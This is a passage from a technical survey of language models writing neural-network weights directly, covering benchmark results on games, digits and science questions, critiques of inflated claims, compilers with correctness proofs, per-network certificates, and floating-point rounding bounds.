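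Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, objected that Takehi and colleagues had left out the obvious baseline, which is the same strategy in ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues supplied one by giving several models the same prompt but asking for a Python program instead of weights. The scores are averages over 1,000 games, with one program per game and usually several networks:

| Writer | Breakout program | Breakout network | Asterix program | Asterix network |
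|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 580.2 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 78.7 | 31.1 | 300.8 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 626.1 | 112.0 | 74.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 695.7 | 456.9 | 127.0 | 66.2 |

The Breakout average for Opus 5.5 counts two runs as zero because the model used up its output limit before writing any weights. Its one finished network scored 336. The program outperforms the network in every pair, and models wrote good programs about one generation before they wrote good networks. The new ability in September 2026 was translating a strategy into weights.

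*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* made the same comparison on games that no model could have seen. Lehmann used 20 unpublished families of puzzle games, each with 6 to 12 levels on a 64 × 64 grid of colored cells. A language model received each game's source code, but Lehmann withheld about half the levels, always including the last, and five of the game's ten visual styles. The model then had to produce a player for the withheld levels, with up to three rounds of feedback from the levels it had been given.

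Writers worked in three formats. They could set the 57,289 weights of a fixed network, design a network of their own with up to 150,000 weights, or write a Python program. The four strongest writers solved these shares of attempts on the missing levels:

| Writer | Fixed network | Own network design | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
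| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

Replaying old solutions or repeating a fixed pattern of moves solved at most 4%, so the written networks do respond to what is on the screen. New visual styles lowered the fixed networks' success rate by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Their success rate fell much more on harder games, from 89% of attempts on easy games to 40% on medium ones, 27% on hard ones and zero on the single very hard game. Python programs solved at least 96% at every difficulty level.

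The fixed network was large enough for these games. When Lehmann trained it on the missing levels themselves, it solved 90%, so suitable weights exist and the writers failed to find them. Without feedback, a written network solved at least half the attempts only where the same writer's program also did. The main obstacle was expressing a known solution within a given architecture rather than understanding the game, which is why the freedom to design an architecture helped so much.

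The self-designed networks are close to being programs. In them, 93% of the weights are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small integers or powers of two. For the fixed networks, the shares are 97% and 86%. The weights implement logic gates, for example computing "not x" as 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) and "x and y" as a product. When Lehmann restricted Python programs to the same kinds of loops and the same amount of computation, they still did better than the networks, at 91% against 79%. An ordinary Python player was also faster, taking a median of 0.8 milliseconds per move, compared with 5 to 24 for a network on a graphics card.

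For tasks like these, a network is a slower and less reliable way to store a program. Its main potential advantage is that its owner could train it further, but in Lehmann's experiments standard training destroyed most of the behavior written into the weights.

### Tasks that have no compact program

Breakout can be played well with a short rule, but most tasks for which people use neural networks have no such rule. Goworek and colleagues tested one of these tasks, classifying handwritten digits. As with the games, the language model had to write the weights in one reply, without tools or access to the images. The network again had two layers of 32 units, now with 784 inputs for the pixels and ten outputs for the digits.

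Astra's three networks classified 55.7%, 47.2% and 46.0% of the 10,000 test images correctly, an average of 49.6%. Random guessing would get about 10% right. A simple template classifier, which compares each image with the average image of each digit, gets 82.0%, and the same architecture trained on 60,000 images gets 96.7%. Astra designed its networks sensibly, with detectors for strokes, bars and loops in the first layer and several hand-drawn variants of each digit in the second. They recognized 0s and 1s fairly well (74% to 86%) but 9s badly (17% to 23%).

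Recall does not explain the scores. When asked for networks that read digits rotated by a quarter turn, Astra wrote networks that averaged 49.4% and did poorly on upright digits. So Astra can turn a general idea of what digits look like into working weights. But that idea contains much less information than the images do, and even simply averaging the images extracts more.

The higher scores that Toumbourou got from Claude Fable 5.2 fit this explanation, since Claude had feedback from 10,000 training images. In the best run, its first attempt scored 71%. It spent 22 of the 50 rounds taking measurements, rebuilt the classifier from them in round 31, and finished at 91.3%. The network was also of a different type, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, much of the improvement came from data, and by the end Claude's work was closer to doing statistics by hand than to writing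 weights from a description.

Factual knowledge is easier to write down, but there is a lot of it. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had three language models build networks for 3,530 science questions with four options each, after seeing only ten examples. When the models could choose the network's structure, all three wrote tables of facts. One row, for example, holds "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". A fixed procedure matches the rows against the question and each option. The best table, written by Opus 5.5, has 3.35 million parameters and answered 54.4% correctly. Small transformers written by the same model reached 36.1%. A pretrained language model with 752 million parameters reached 82.1% after training on 3,358 labeled questions.

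These tables are easy to inspect and correct. In the versions that Ok and Lee tested, deleting one row changed about one answer in the entire test. But, as with handwritten digits, nobody has an exact specification of the right answers, so nobody can prove the table correct. For tasks without a compact program, language models write weaker networks, and even a good network could get only a statistical estimate of its accuracy.

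### The larger claims and their critics

Takehi and colleagues drew much broader conclusions from their experiments. They described Astra's abilities as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms" and predicted that language models would soon optimize neural network weights, a task training algorithms now perform.

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) thinks a good human researcher could have done every task in the post. People have written transformer weights by hand before, and anyone who can express a task as a simple program can express it as a network. Goedecke compares writing weights to writing machine code. It is impressive that a language model can do it, but writing source code and compiling it is still the better method.

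Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected to how the original post combined its results. Honnibal sorted the experiments by method and found that Astra read raw weights without tools in only three of them, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For the headline result, Astra had Python and could run the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B on up to 50 batches of practice problems. It edited 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

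Maier adds that this edit made Qwen less likely to get stuck repeating itself but did not improve its mathematics. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Maier considers the game scores solid because they come from many games and complete public logs, but notes that Takehi and colleagues had only one written network for each game.

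The largest network Astra wrote plays Go on a 9 × 9 board and has 1.5 million weights. The version Astra wrote without running it won 26% to 43% of its games against a PPO network of the same size. The win rate rose to 70% to 79% when Astra could run its network up to 50 times while working on it.

The replication shows that Astra can write working networks and that, as Goedecke and Maier argue, it does so by compiling a strategy into weights. The prediction that language models will replace training has much less support. For that to happen, they would have to write good networks for tasks like digit recognition, where written weights have so far done worst.

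### Where writing succeeds and fails

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) tested Astra on 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analyzing small networks. Astra could not use training or fitting, and could run a network at most 50 times per problem. It solved 83% of the problems. On construction problems, it passed all 85 in which the specification determined the answer, but only 19 of the 41 whose grade depended on real data it had not seen. Across the benchmark, 241 of its 243 failures involved weights that came from training.

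*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests language models on 42 tasks, with a score from 0 to 1 that rewards success and penalizes damage to a network's other abilities. The best two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.86 and 0.83 at writing networks from scratch, though on only six tasks. They scored 0.57 and 0.40 at repairing networks, and about 0.2 at compressing them without data.

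Both models were also bad at recognizing impossible requests. Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. These requests were for edits to trained models, but the weakness would matter for constructed networks too, because a language model that fails to detect an impossible specification may return, without warning, a network that violates it.

The most consistent success is on small algorithmic tasks. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Opus 5.5 write transformers for 13 such tasks, including multiplication, sorting and edit distance. The model could revise its work over 30 to 50 rounds and was instructed to keep the weights understandable. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. Across runs, the smallest network that was fully accurate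 on the visible examples had a median of 166 parameters. Opus 5.5 also described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from that text with no loss of accuracy.

The same method gave weaker results on language. For sentiment classification, Opus 5.5 wrote detectors for 1,515 word patterns and a crude rule that reverses the sentiment of positive words after a negation. On paraphrase detection, its networks did worse than a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

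Mehta and colleagues warn that a perfect test score does not guarantee a correct output on every input, and their network for greatest common divisors shows why. It repeatedly replaces a pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which leaves the greatest common divisor unchanged, until the pair is (g, 0) and g is the answer. Three ReLU units are enough for one replacement:

- |A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)
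- min(A, B) = ReLU(A) − ReLU(A − B)

The network repeats this block 1,000 times. That is always enough for whole numbers up to 999, because each replacement is one subtraction, one number reaches zero after at most 999 subtractions, and one more step may be needed to put the zero in second place. The pair (999, 1) uses all 1,000 steps. But starting from (2000, 1), the network stops at (1000, 1), although the correct answer is 1.

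The argument above reveals this limit, which a test on three-digit numbers could not do. It also proves that the repeated block is correct in exact arithmetic for every pair of numbers up to 999. A certificate for the whole network would have to cover the parts that read and write the digits too.

### One check per network

That argument applies to one network, whereas a proof of compiler correctness would cover every program the compiler accepts, because a compiler follows fixed rules. A language model follows no such rules, and its results vary. The same prompt produced Breakout networks that scored 514, 550 and 307, and only 31 of Astra's 60 attempts at Lehmann's fixed network with feedback solved at least half of the missing levels. A good record therefore gives only a statistical estimate of whether the next network will be correct, so someone has to check each network separately.

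However, the check does not have to rely on the language model that wrote the weights, because a certificate concerns only the finished weights, as with the twelve networks in *Spec2Weights*. This works only where there is an exact specification, and achieving a high score in Breakout is not an exact specification. For a game or a control task, it may be more realistic to prove that a policy written by a language model never violates some safety requirement.

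Alternatively, a language model could write a program and a proven compiler could turn it into the network, since language models write better programs than weights. Only the program would then need checking, and ordinary software verification has many tools for that. But this approach would not reproduce all of the success of the Python players in Lehmann's study, because they could simulate the game and search for a solution without any fixed limit on computation, which a RASP program cannot do.

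## Proving that a network matches its specification on every input

Researchers have proved some compilers correct and have certified some finished networks one at a time, mostly for networks that are simpler than transformers.

### Proving a compiler correct

Cajal is a small programming language with booleans, conditionals and functions. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, designed it so that every program compiles to a linear network, which only multiplies by weights and adds. The compiler represents "true" as the vector (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1). A function from booleans to booleans becomes a matrix whose first column is its output for "true" and whose second column is its output for "false". The matrix for "not" is therefore:

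| | input true | input false |
|---|---|---|
| **output true** | 0 | 1 |
| **output false** | 1 | 0 |

A conditional becomes a weighted sum. If the condition compiles to (α₁, α₂), then "if condition then A else B" compiles to α₁A + α₂B. When the condition is true, α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, so the sum equals A.

The correctness theorem covers complete programs that return a boolean. The compiled form of such a program equals (1, 0) if the program evaluates to "true" and (0, 1) if it evaluates to "false". The proof uses induction on evaluation to show that if the compiler handles every smaller evaluation inside a program correctly, it also handles the whole program correctly. For a conditional with a true condition, the induction assumption is that the condition compiles to (1, 0) and A compiles to the right vector, so the weighted sum is also right.

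Applying a function to an argument is the difficult case. The language substitutes the argument into the function's body and evaluates the result, while the network multiplies a matrix by a vector. To show that the two results agree, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that the compiled body is linear in the vector that represents its variable. A linear function is determined by its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those values are the columns of the matrix.

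Cajal requires a program to use each variable exactly once when it runs because of this lemma. The program "if x then false else x" breaks this rule. With x = (α₁, α₂), it would compile to (α₁α₂, α₁ + α₂²), which contains products of inputs, so no matrix can represent it. The program "if x then false else false" returns the same result and uses x only once.

Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling to Recurrent Neurons*, added natural numbers and loops that repeat a step a given number of times. The number n becomes a sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … with a 1 at position n and 0 everywhere else. A loop that starts from a vector s and repeatedly applies a matrix A compiles to

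x₀s + x₁As + x₂A²s + …

Only the term for n remains, so the result is Aⁿs, as required. The induction needs one more case for loops and again depends on linearity. The sequences are infinite in the theory, so a real network needs a maximum number of repetitions.

These proofs cover the compilation rules in exact real arithmetic, but not the program that implements them. For the version with loops, that program is a prototype of about 200 lines of Python.

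Sheneman (2026), in *The Neural Compiler*, gives a similar theorem for scientific formulas. The compiler first breaks a formula into steps that each perform one operation. The formula for a pendulum, −(g/L) sin θ, becomes:

```
t1 = g / L
t2 = 0 - t1
t3 = sin(theta)
t4 = t2 * t3
```

The proof covers the steps in this list in order. If every earlier step has the right value, the next step applies the right operation to the right inputs, so its value is also right. The theorem holds only on the program's safe domain, which Sheneman defines as the inputs for which no step divides by zero or takes the square root of a negative number or the logarithm of a non-positive number. For the pendulum, that means every input with L ≠ 0.

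This result is easier than Cajal's because the compiled module calls the division and sine functions of PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, whereas Cajal has to express everything in weights. The module is also exact only in that it matches the source formula as PyTorch would compute it, including rounding. The published argument is a sketch that covers basic operations and loops, but not the language's general recursion, which stops at a fixed depth.

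### Which transformer compilers have proofs

Tracr and ALTA, the two best-known transformer compilers, have not been proved correct. In 2025, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues knew of no correctness proof for any compiler that turns programs with discrete data into neural networks. Lindner and colleagues used Tracr to compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, after modifying a few of them, and Shaw and colleagues explained ALTA through a worked example and tested its output, but these results are evidence only about particular programs.

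Theorists had already proved closely related results, though. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) translates C-RASP, a variant of RASP, into transformers with soft attention. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add counts and compare them. To accept strings with at least as many b's as a's, for example, it counts both letters and compares the counts at the last position. The construction does not need to imitate hard attention, because a soft-attention head can return the fraction of positions so far that meet a condition, as in Tracr's "fraction of x" example, and comparing two such fractions is the same as comparing the counts.

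A proof about translation is more useful when we can also prove properties of the source program. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) does this for C-RASP by translating its programs into Lustre, a language with mature model checkers (tools that try to prove a property for every possible input). These proofs don't cover a transformer's weights directly, so they apply to the transformer only if its translation from C-RASP was correct.

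Two papers from 2026 combine written theorems with working code. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* compiles Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, into transformers that write out their intermediate steps. *Latest Exact Match Attention* gives compilers in both directions between transformers and programs for a word-RAM, a model closer to a real processor.

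| Compiler | Source | Evidence of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | RASP | Tests on example programs |
| ALTA | ALTA programs | Tests on example programs |
| Loom | A subset of C | Proof for the subtraction step, 111 tests |
| *Counting Like Transformers* | C-RASP | Written proof |
| *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* | Turing machines | Written proof, tests on small random machines that halt |
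| *Latest Exact Match Attention* | Word-RAM programs | Written proof, tests on selected examples |
| *Compiling to transformers* | Cajal | Proof |

The tests still matter where there is a proof, because a written proof covers only the mathematical construction, and the code that produces the weights can have bugs. Unlike the others, *Compiling to transformers* lets programs leave parts open for training to fill in.

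Computer-checked proofs about constructed transformers are rarer. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, used the proof checker Lean to verify that a transformer with explicitly stated weights performs one round of belief propagation, an algorithm for combining probabilities across related yes-or-no propositions. The proof covers one algorithm, not a whole language of programs. The transformer uses a smooth sigmoid instead of ReLU in its feed-forward layers, and its probabilities are guaranteed to be exact only when the propositions form a tree. The paper's much broader claims, such as those about why language models hallucinate, do not follow from this result.

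### Certifying one network at a time

*Spec2Weights* has the widest collection of certificates so far. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took 15 networks that a language model had written from plain-language specifications and looked for the cheapest proof for each one. They certified 12 as exact, or in the case of tic-tac-toe as never losing, and a thirteenth within an error bound:

| Network | Weights | Certified domain | Method |
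|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic circuit | 8,840 | All 327,680 inputs | Enumeration |
| Day of the week | 19,207 | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | Enumeration |
| Roman numerals | 513 | 1 to 3,999 | Enumeration |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9,481 | All games | Enumeration |
| Internet routing | 1,320 | All 2³² addresses | Enumeration |
| Card-number checksum | 31,298 | All 10¹⁶ strings | Dynamic programming |
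| Sudoku checker | 177,878 | All 9⁸¹ filled grids | Template |
| Hydrogen counter | 127 | Neutral molecules of six elements | Template |
| Chess check | 194,618 | Boards with one white king, kings apart | SMT solver |
| Gene finder | 6,889 | DNA of any length | Breadth-first search |
| Shortest paths | 177 | Graphs of any size, distances up to 4,096 | Induction |
| Maze distances | 225 | Grids of any size, up to 1.39 million steps | Induction |
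| Income tax | 161 | Incomes up to $2 million | Error bound |

No certificate took much more than a minute on an ordinary processor. The day-of-week network passed only after its one wrong constant was corrected.

Enumeration checks the network on every input, though one run can cover many inputs. There are 2³² (about 4.3 billion) internet addresses, but the routing network uses only 20 of the 32 address bits, and no route in the specification depends on the other 12. Checking all 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of those 20 bits therefore covers every address, and it took 23 seconds.

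A template check inspects a network's weights instead of running it. The Sudoku network has 243 hidden units, one for each digit in each row, column and box. Each unit takes the nine cells of its group as input and outputs 1 if its digit is missing and 0 otherwise. A filled grid is valid if no digit is missing from any group, so it is valid exactly when all 243 units output 0. Once a program has confirmed that every weight has the value this design requires, this argument proves the network correct on all 9⁸¹ (about 2 × 10⁷⁷) filled grids.

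Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the chess network with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any variable values satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. They wrote the board, the network's sums and the rules for check as conditions, then had the solver search for a board on which the network's output contradicts the rules. The solver proved that no such board exists, handling each of the king's 64 possible squares separately.

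Solvers can also help build networks. In *Designing Neural Networks Using Logical Specs* (2020), Singh, Vasic and Khurshid used one to find weights for individual logic gates. The solver proposes weights, and a second query searches for an input on which the gate is wrong. If there is one, it becomes a new condition for the next proposal. If there is none, the gate is finished. Their tool assembles the gates into a network for a longer specification, and the solver can then check the whole network.

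The gene finder reads DNA three letters at a time and keeps an internal state between steps. Its inputs can be any length, so they can't all be listed. To build the certificate, a search starts from the initial state, applies all 64 possible triplets, and repeats this for every new state it finds. The search finds only three states. All 192 transitions lead to one of these three, so no DNA string can put the network in any other state. The remaining step is to check the output for each combination of state and triplet.

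The tax network needs a different argument because income can take any value in a range. The network's output and the tax schedule are both made of straight lines joined at bends, so the difference between them is greatest at a bend or at an end of the range. That difference is at most 2.1 cents when calculated with exact fractions, and a bound on rounding errors accounts for the rest of the $1.90 guarantee.

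The two remaining networks have no exact answer to match. One decodes messages corrupted by random noise, and the other detects which way a noisy pattern of dots has moved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the motion network always makes the statistically best guess, and that the decoder picks the most likely message except near ties.

### How 145 states settle 10¹⁶ strings

The Luhn check doubles every second digit, replaces any two-digit result with the sum of its digits (a doubled 5 becomes 10, then 1), and adds everything up. The string is valid if the total is a multiple of 10. Each digit contributes between 0 and 9, so the total S for sixteen digits has 145 possible values, from 0 to 144.

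The network has ten inputs for each digit, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. A hidden unit therefore just adds up one weight per digit. All the hidden units that the network uses have the same input weights and differ only in their biases, so each one sees the string only through S. Three such units are enough to detect a particular total k, because

ReLU(S − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(S − k) + ReLU(S − k − 1)

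equals 1 if S = k and 0 for every other whole number S. Detectors for 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 140 recognize all the valid strings.

The certificate does not depend on the network having this design. The checker uses dynamic programming to work through the string one digit at a time. Each state consists of the running sums in all 192 hidden units and the true running total modulo 10, which the checker calculates directly from the Luhn rule. Starting from one state, the checker tries all ten digits from each state and merges identical results, since they cannot differ later. This leaves 10 states after one digit, 19 after two and 145 after sixteen. The whole process takes about 11,000 steps instead of 10¹⁶ runs of the network.

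The checker then compares the network's answer with the correct one for each of the 145 final states. This covers every string because strings in the same state always have the same network output, which depends only on those sums, and the same correct answer, which depends only on the remainder. The state for a total of 72 alone represents more than 300 trillion strings.

A mistake in the weights would show up at this point. Suppose the network added 2 instead of 1 for a doubled 5. It would then compute a total of 10 for some strings whose true total is 9, and the checker would find a state with remainder 9 that the network accepts.

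### One check for graphs of every size

The shortest-path network repeats the same calculation at every node of a graph. Each node holds a number c, its closeness to the starting node. The starting node begins at 4,096 and all the others at 0. In each round, a node takes every neighbor's closeness and subtracts the length of the connecting edge. Its new closeness is the larger of c and m, where m is the largest of these results. After the last round, the network subtracts each node's closeness from 4,096 to get its distance.

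Take three nodes, s, a and b, with edges of length 2 between s and a, 1 between a and b, and 5 between s and b. Starting from s, the closeness values are:

| Round | s | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,094 | 4,091 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 4,094 | 4,093 |

In round 1, b's distance is 5, the length of the direct edge. In round 2, it falls to 3, the length of the route through a. The final distances are 0, 2 and 3.

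The certificate for all graphs has a finite part and an induction. The finite part checks that the network's weights compute the larger of c and m, using the formula ReLU(c) + ReLU(m − c). The checker confirmed this for every whole number c from 0 to 4,096 and every m from −5 to 4,096, about 16.8 million pairs. It also confirmed that the rest of the 177 weights, nearly all zero, do not interfere.

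The induction shows that after t rounds, every node's closeness is 4,096 minus the length of the shortest path to it that has at most t edges, or 0 if there is no such path or it is too long. This is true at the start. If it is true after t rounds, then the shortest path of at most t + 1 edges to a node either has at most t edges, and c already accounts for it, or reaches a neighbor in t edges and then takes one more, and m accounts for it. Taking the larger value picks the shorter path. A neighbor that no path has reached yet contributes a negative number, which never replaces a 0.

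A shortest path never visits a node twice, so a graph with V nodes needs at most V − 1 rounds. The argument places no limit on V, but it requires edge lengths to be whole numbers from 1 to 5. It also shows that there is a limit of 4,096 on distances, which earlier tests had missed.

The maze network works the same way on a grid. A cell's next state depends on whether it is a wall or the goal, and on whether the network has already reached it or any of its four neighbors. Only 80 combinations can occur, and the network handles all of them correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also certified two networks outside the 15, both for Conway's Game of Life, by checking all 512 possible 3 × 3 neighborhoods. This covers every board with wraparound edges and sides of at least three cells.

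### Thirty new specifications

The 15 networks came from the team's own notebook, so they are weak evidence of how often a language model's first attempt would pass. To measure this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues randomly generated 30 new specifications: ten check-digit schemes, ten routing tables, five calendars and five tax schedules. One check-digit scheme, for example, gives each of eight digits its own lookup table and multiplier, and accepts a string if the total is a multiple of 13. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot have seen these tables in training, though it would know the types of problem.

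For each specification, a fresh session of the model wrote a Python program that sets the network's weights. The model could use Python for arithmetic on the specification but not to run the network or search for weights, and its first submission was final. All 25 networks for check digits, routing and calendars were certifiably exact. The five tax networks passed a looser rule, fixed in advance, which allowed an error of up to $1 at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million. Each one's largest error was between 7 and 11 cents.

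The team then gave the same specifications to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that can run on a single computer. It had one attempt without running code, and later a second run with more room for reasoning and the chance to fix Python errors. These are the numbers that passed, with the looser rule for tax:

| Writer | Routing | Check digits | Calendars | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
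| Qwen, first run | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 23 of 30 |
| Qwen, second run | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 25 of 30 |

Without the tax schedules, Qwen's results are 19 and 20 out of 25. It ran out of room for reasoning on every calendar, even in the second run.

These success rates only estimate how reliable the writers are. If the 30 specifications were independent, 25 exact networks would imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 68%. They are not really independent, because they come from four families and the sessions often arrived at the same design. All ten check-digit networks, for instance, use the kind of detector described above for single totals. The prompts also hinted at the solution by mentioning per-digit tables as an example of permitted arithmetic.

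### Faults that random tests miss

The certificates can also show whether a damaged network is still exact. For the mutation test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues made 800 variants, 200 from each of four networks, by setting one weight to zero, flipping its sign, or adding or subtracting 1. The certificates settled every case, showing that 567 variants were faulty and 233 were still exact. Testing on random inputs missed 42 of the faulty ones.

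Only 3,876 of the 10¹⁶ input strings to the card-number network have a total of exactly 140, because the digits' contributions must add up to just 4 less than the maximum. A network that got only this total wrong would pass practically any random test. The certificate checks all 145 states in the same way, including the one for 140.

### Why these proofs are cheap

Proving properties of ReLU networks is hard in general, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that this is true even when every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The proofs here are fast because the networks combine small whole-number weights with few active units and a regular structure, which leaves only 145 reachable states for card numbers and three for DNA. The chess network has 194,618 weights, but only 2,337 of them are nonzero. Whole numbers also help because computers can add them without rounding errors up to a known size, so a proof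 in exact arithmetic still holds for the network as it runs.

Whoever writes the checker also has to know the network's structure. The team chose dynamic programming for the checksum network and a template for the Sudoku network because they understood how those networks worked. A network with the same behavior but a different design might need a new method or have no efficient proof. A compiler proof avoids this problem because the compiler always uses the same designs.

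Bhattacharjee and colleagues left out transformers because earlier work on compilers already covered them, but their methods would not transfer easily to transformers anyway. Soft attention uses exponentials, which rarely give whole numbers, so a transformer's internal values would seldom match exactly the way the card-number sums do. Every certified task also has an exact specification short enough for a person to write down, unlike handwritten digit recognition.

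## Keeping the proof true in floating-point arithmetic

A certificate usually applies to exact whole numbers or fractions, but the network runs on a processor that rounds. Every proof in the previous section therefore needs a further step to show that its result still holds with rounding, and for some networks that step works only in particular number formats.

### Rounding and the order of addition

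Float32 has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. The next whole number, 16,777,217, needs 25 digits, so the processor rounds it. This rounding means the result of a sum can depend on the order of operations. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the 1 is rounded away. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

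Users seldom choose the order in which numbers are added. A graphics card divides a long sum among many small processors, and different software libraries divide it differently. Some libraries also change the calculation itself. Winograd convolution, for example, uses fewer multiplications by computing intermediate values that do not appear in the network's definition.

Many systems also reduce precision to save time. Float16 has 11 significant binary digits, and so does TF32, a format that Nvidia graphics cards use for fast matrix multiplication. Bfloat16 has only 8.

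### A condition for exact results

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a condition under which none of this rounding happens in float32. A unit adds up products of weights and inputs, plus a bias. Suppose the products and the bias are all whole-number multiples of one step size, which must be a power of two such as 1 or 1/16. Let M be the sum of their absolute values, measured in steps. If M is at most 2²⁴ for every input in the domain, float32 computes the unit's sum exactly, whatever the order of addition.

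Each term is a whole number of steps no larger than M, so float32 can represent it exactly. The same is true of every partial sum, because its magnitude cannot exceed the sum of its terms' magnitudes. Rounding to nearest doesn't change a number that float32 can represent, so no operation introduces an error. ReLU either keeps the result or replaces it with zero, so the next layer's inputs are also multiples of a fixed step, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

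M measures the size of the terms rather than the size of the result. In the example above, the three terms add up to 1, but M is 33,554,433, about twice the limit.

The certified networks stay well below this limit. The largest M is 44,405 for the card-number network and about 1.3 million for the day-of-week network, whose last layer works in steps of 1/16. For one of the newly generated routing tables, M reaches 2.1 million, an eighth of the limit. For the maze network, M grows by up to 12 with every step, so its certificate stops at 1.39 million steps.

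The condition also makes the results of exhaustive testing apply more widely. Testing the arithmetic circuit on all 327,680 inputs would otherwise prove its behavior only on the machine and software used for the test. Because the circuit meets the condition, the test result holds for every order of addition, provided that each operation uses float32 or a more precise format and rounds to nearest.

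### Bounding the error for other weights

The condition does not help with a weight such as 0.01, which has no short binary form. The step size would have to be tiny, and M would be enormous. For networks with such weights, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate how large the rounding error can get.

Adding n products in float32 gives an error of at most γₙ times the total size of the products, where γₙ = nu/(1 − nu) and u = 2⁻²⁴. For small n this is about n divided by 16.8 million. Let W be a layer's weights, b its biases, h its exact inputs and ε the largest possible error in those inputs. The error in the layer's output is then at most

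|W| ε + γₙ (|W| (|h| + ε) + |b|)

The error bound for each layer has two parts, the error passed on from earlier layers and the layer's own rounding error. ReLU cannot make an error larger, so the same formula applies to each layer in turn. If the exact output is further from a decision threshold than the final bound, the float32 network makes the same decision as the exact one.

The network for Roman numerals is a favorable case for the bound because its early layers use whole numbers and are exact, so only the last layer rounds. That layer adds 33 terms, which makes γₙ about two millionths. The total error, including the imprecision of the stored weights, is at most 0.0088 for every numeral up to 3,999, and it would have to reach 0.5 to change the answer to a different whole number.

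The tax network has less room for rounding error, which accounts for up to $1.88 of its $1.90 error bound. Most of that comes from how the network handles filing status. A bias of −30 turns off the units for a status, and an input of +30 cancels the bias when those units are needed. The network measures income in units of $100,000, so 30 stands for $3 million. Near 30, float32 numbers are 2⁻¹⁹ apart, or about 19 cents, so when the network adds an income to such a number, it rounds the sum to a multiple of about 19 cents.

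The bound assumes that all rounding errors have the same sign, which rarely happens. With PyTorch's order of addition, the tax network is within 18 cents at every whole-dollar income. The five newly generated tax networks passed the same kind of test, but their bounds for any order of addition range from $0.94 to $2.63, so only one of them is certain to stay within $1 regardless of the order.

### Predicting where a network fails

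The same analysis can identify the first input that a network gets wrong. In the shortest-path network, closeness starts at 4,096, so along a path whose edges all have length 5, the 819th node has a closeness of 1. The next subtraction gives −4, which the network replaces with 0, so it reports a distance of 4,096 for the 820th node instead of 4,100. Bhattacharjee and colleagues predicted this failure before running the network. They also correctly predicted that with edges of length 1, the first wrong node would be the 4,097th.

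These failures come from the cap of 4,096 and would happen in exact arithmetic too. Rounding causes no failures in float32, since M is at most 8,197. In float16, rounding causes the failure at the first edge described earlier. It changes 4,091 to 4,092, so the network outputs a distance of 4 instead of 5. Bfloat16 holds only multiples of 16 between 2,048 and 4,096, so 4,091 rounds to 4,096 and the network outputs a distance of 0.

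A smaller cap would solve the problem. The proof of the exactness condition works for float16 with 2¹¹ in place of 2²⁴, so twice the cap plus the longest edge must not exceed 2,048. A cap of 1,021 meets this requirement but makes the domain smaller.

The predictions for the maze network were less precise. For a corridor of 40 cells, the team expected errors to begin between 512 and 700 steps in float16 and between 64 and 90 in bfloat16. They began at 684 and 88. The explanation, which came afterwards, is that an internal counter grows by 3 per step, not by 4 as the team had assumed. The first multiple of 3 that float16 cannot represent exactly is 2,049 (3 × 683), and the first that bfloat16 cannot represent exactly is 261 (3 × 87).

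### Failures on ordinary hardware

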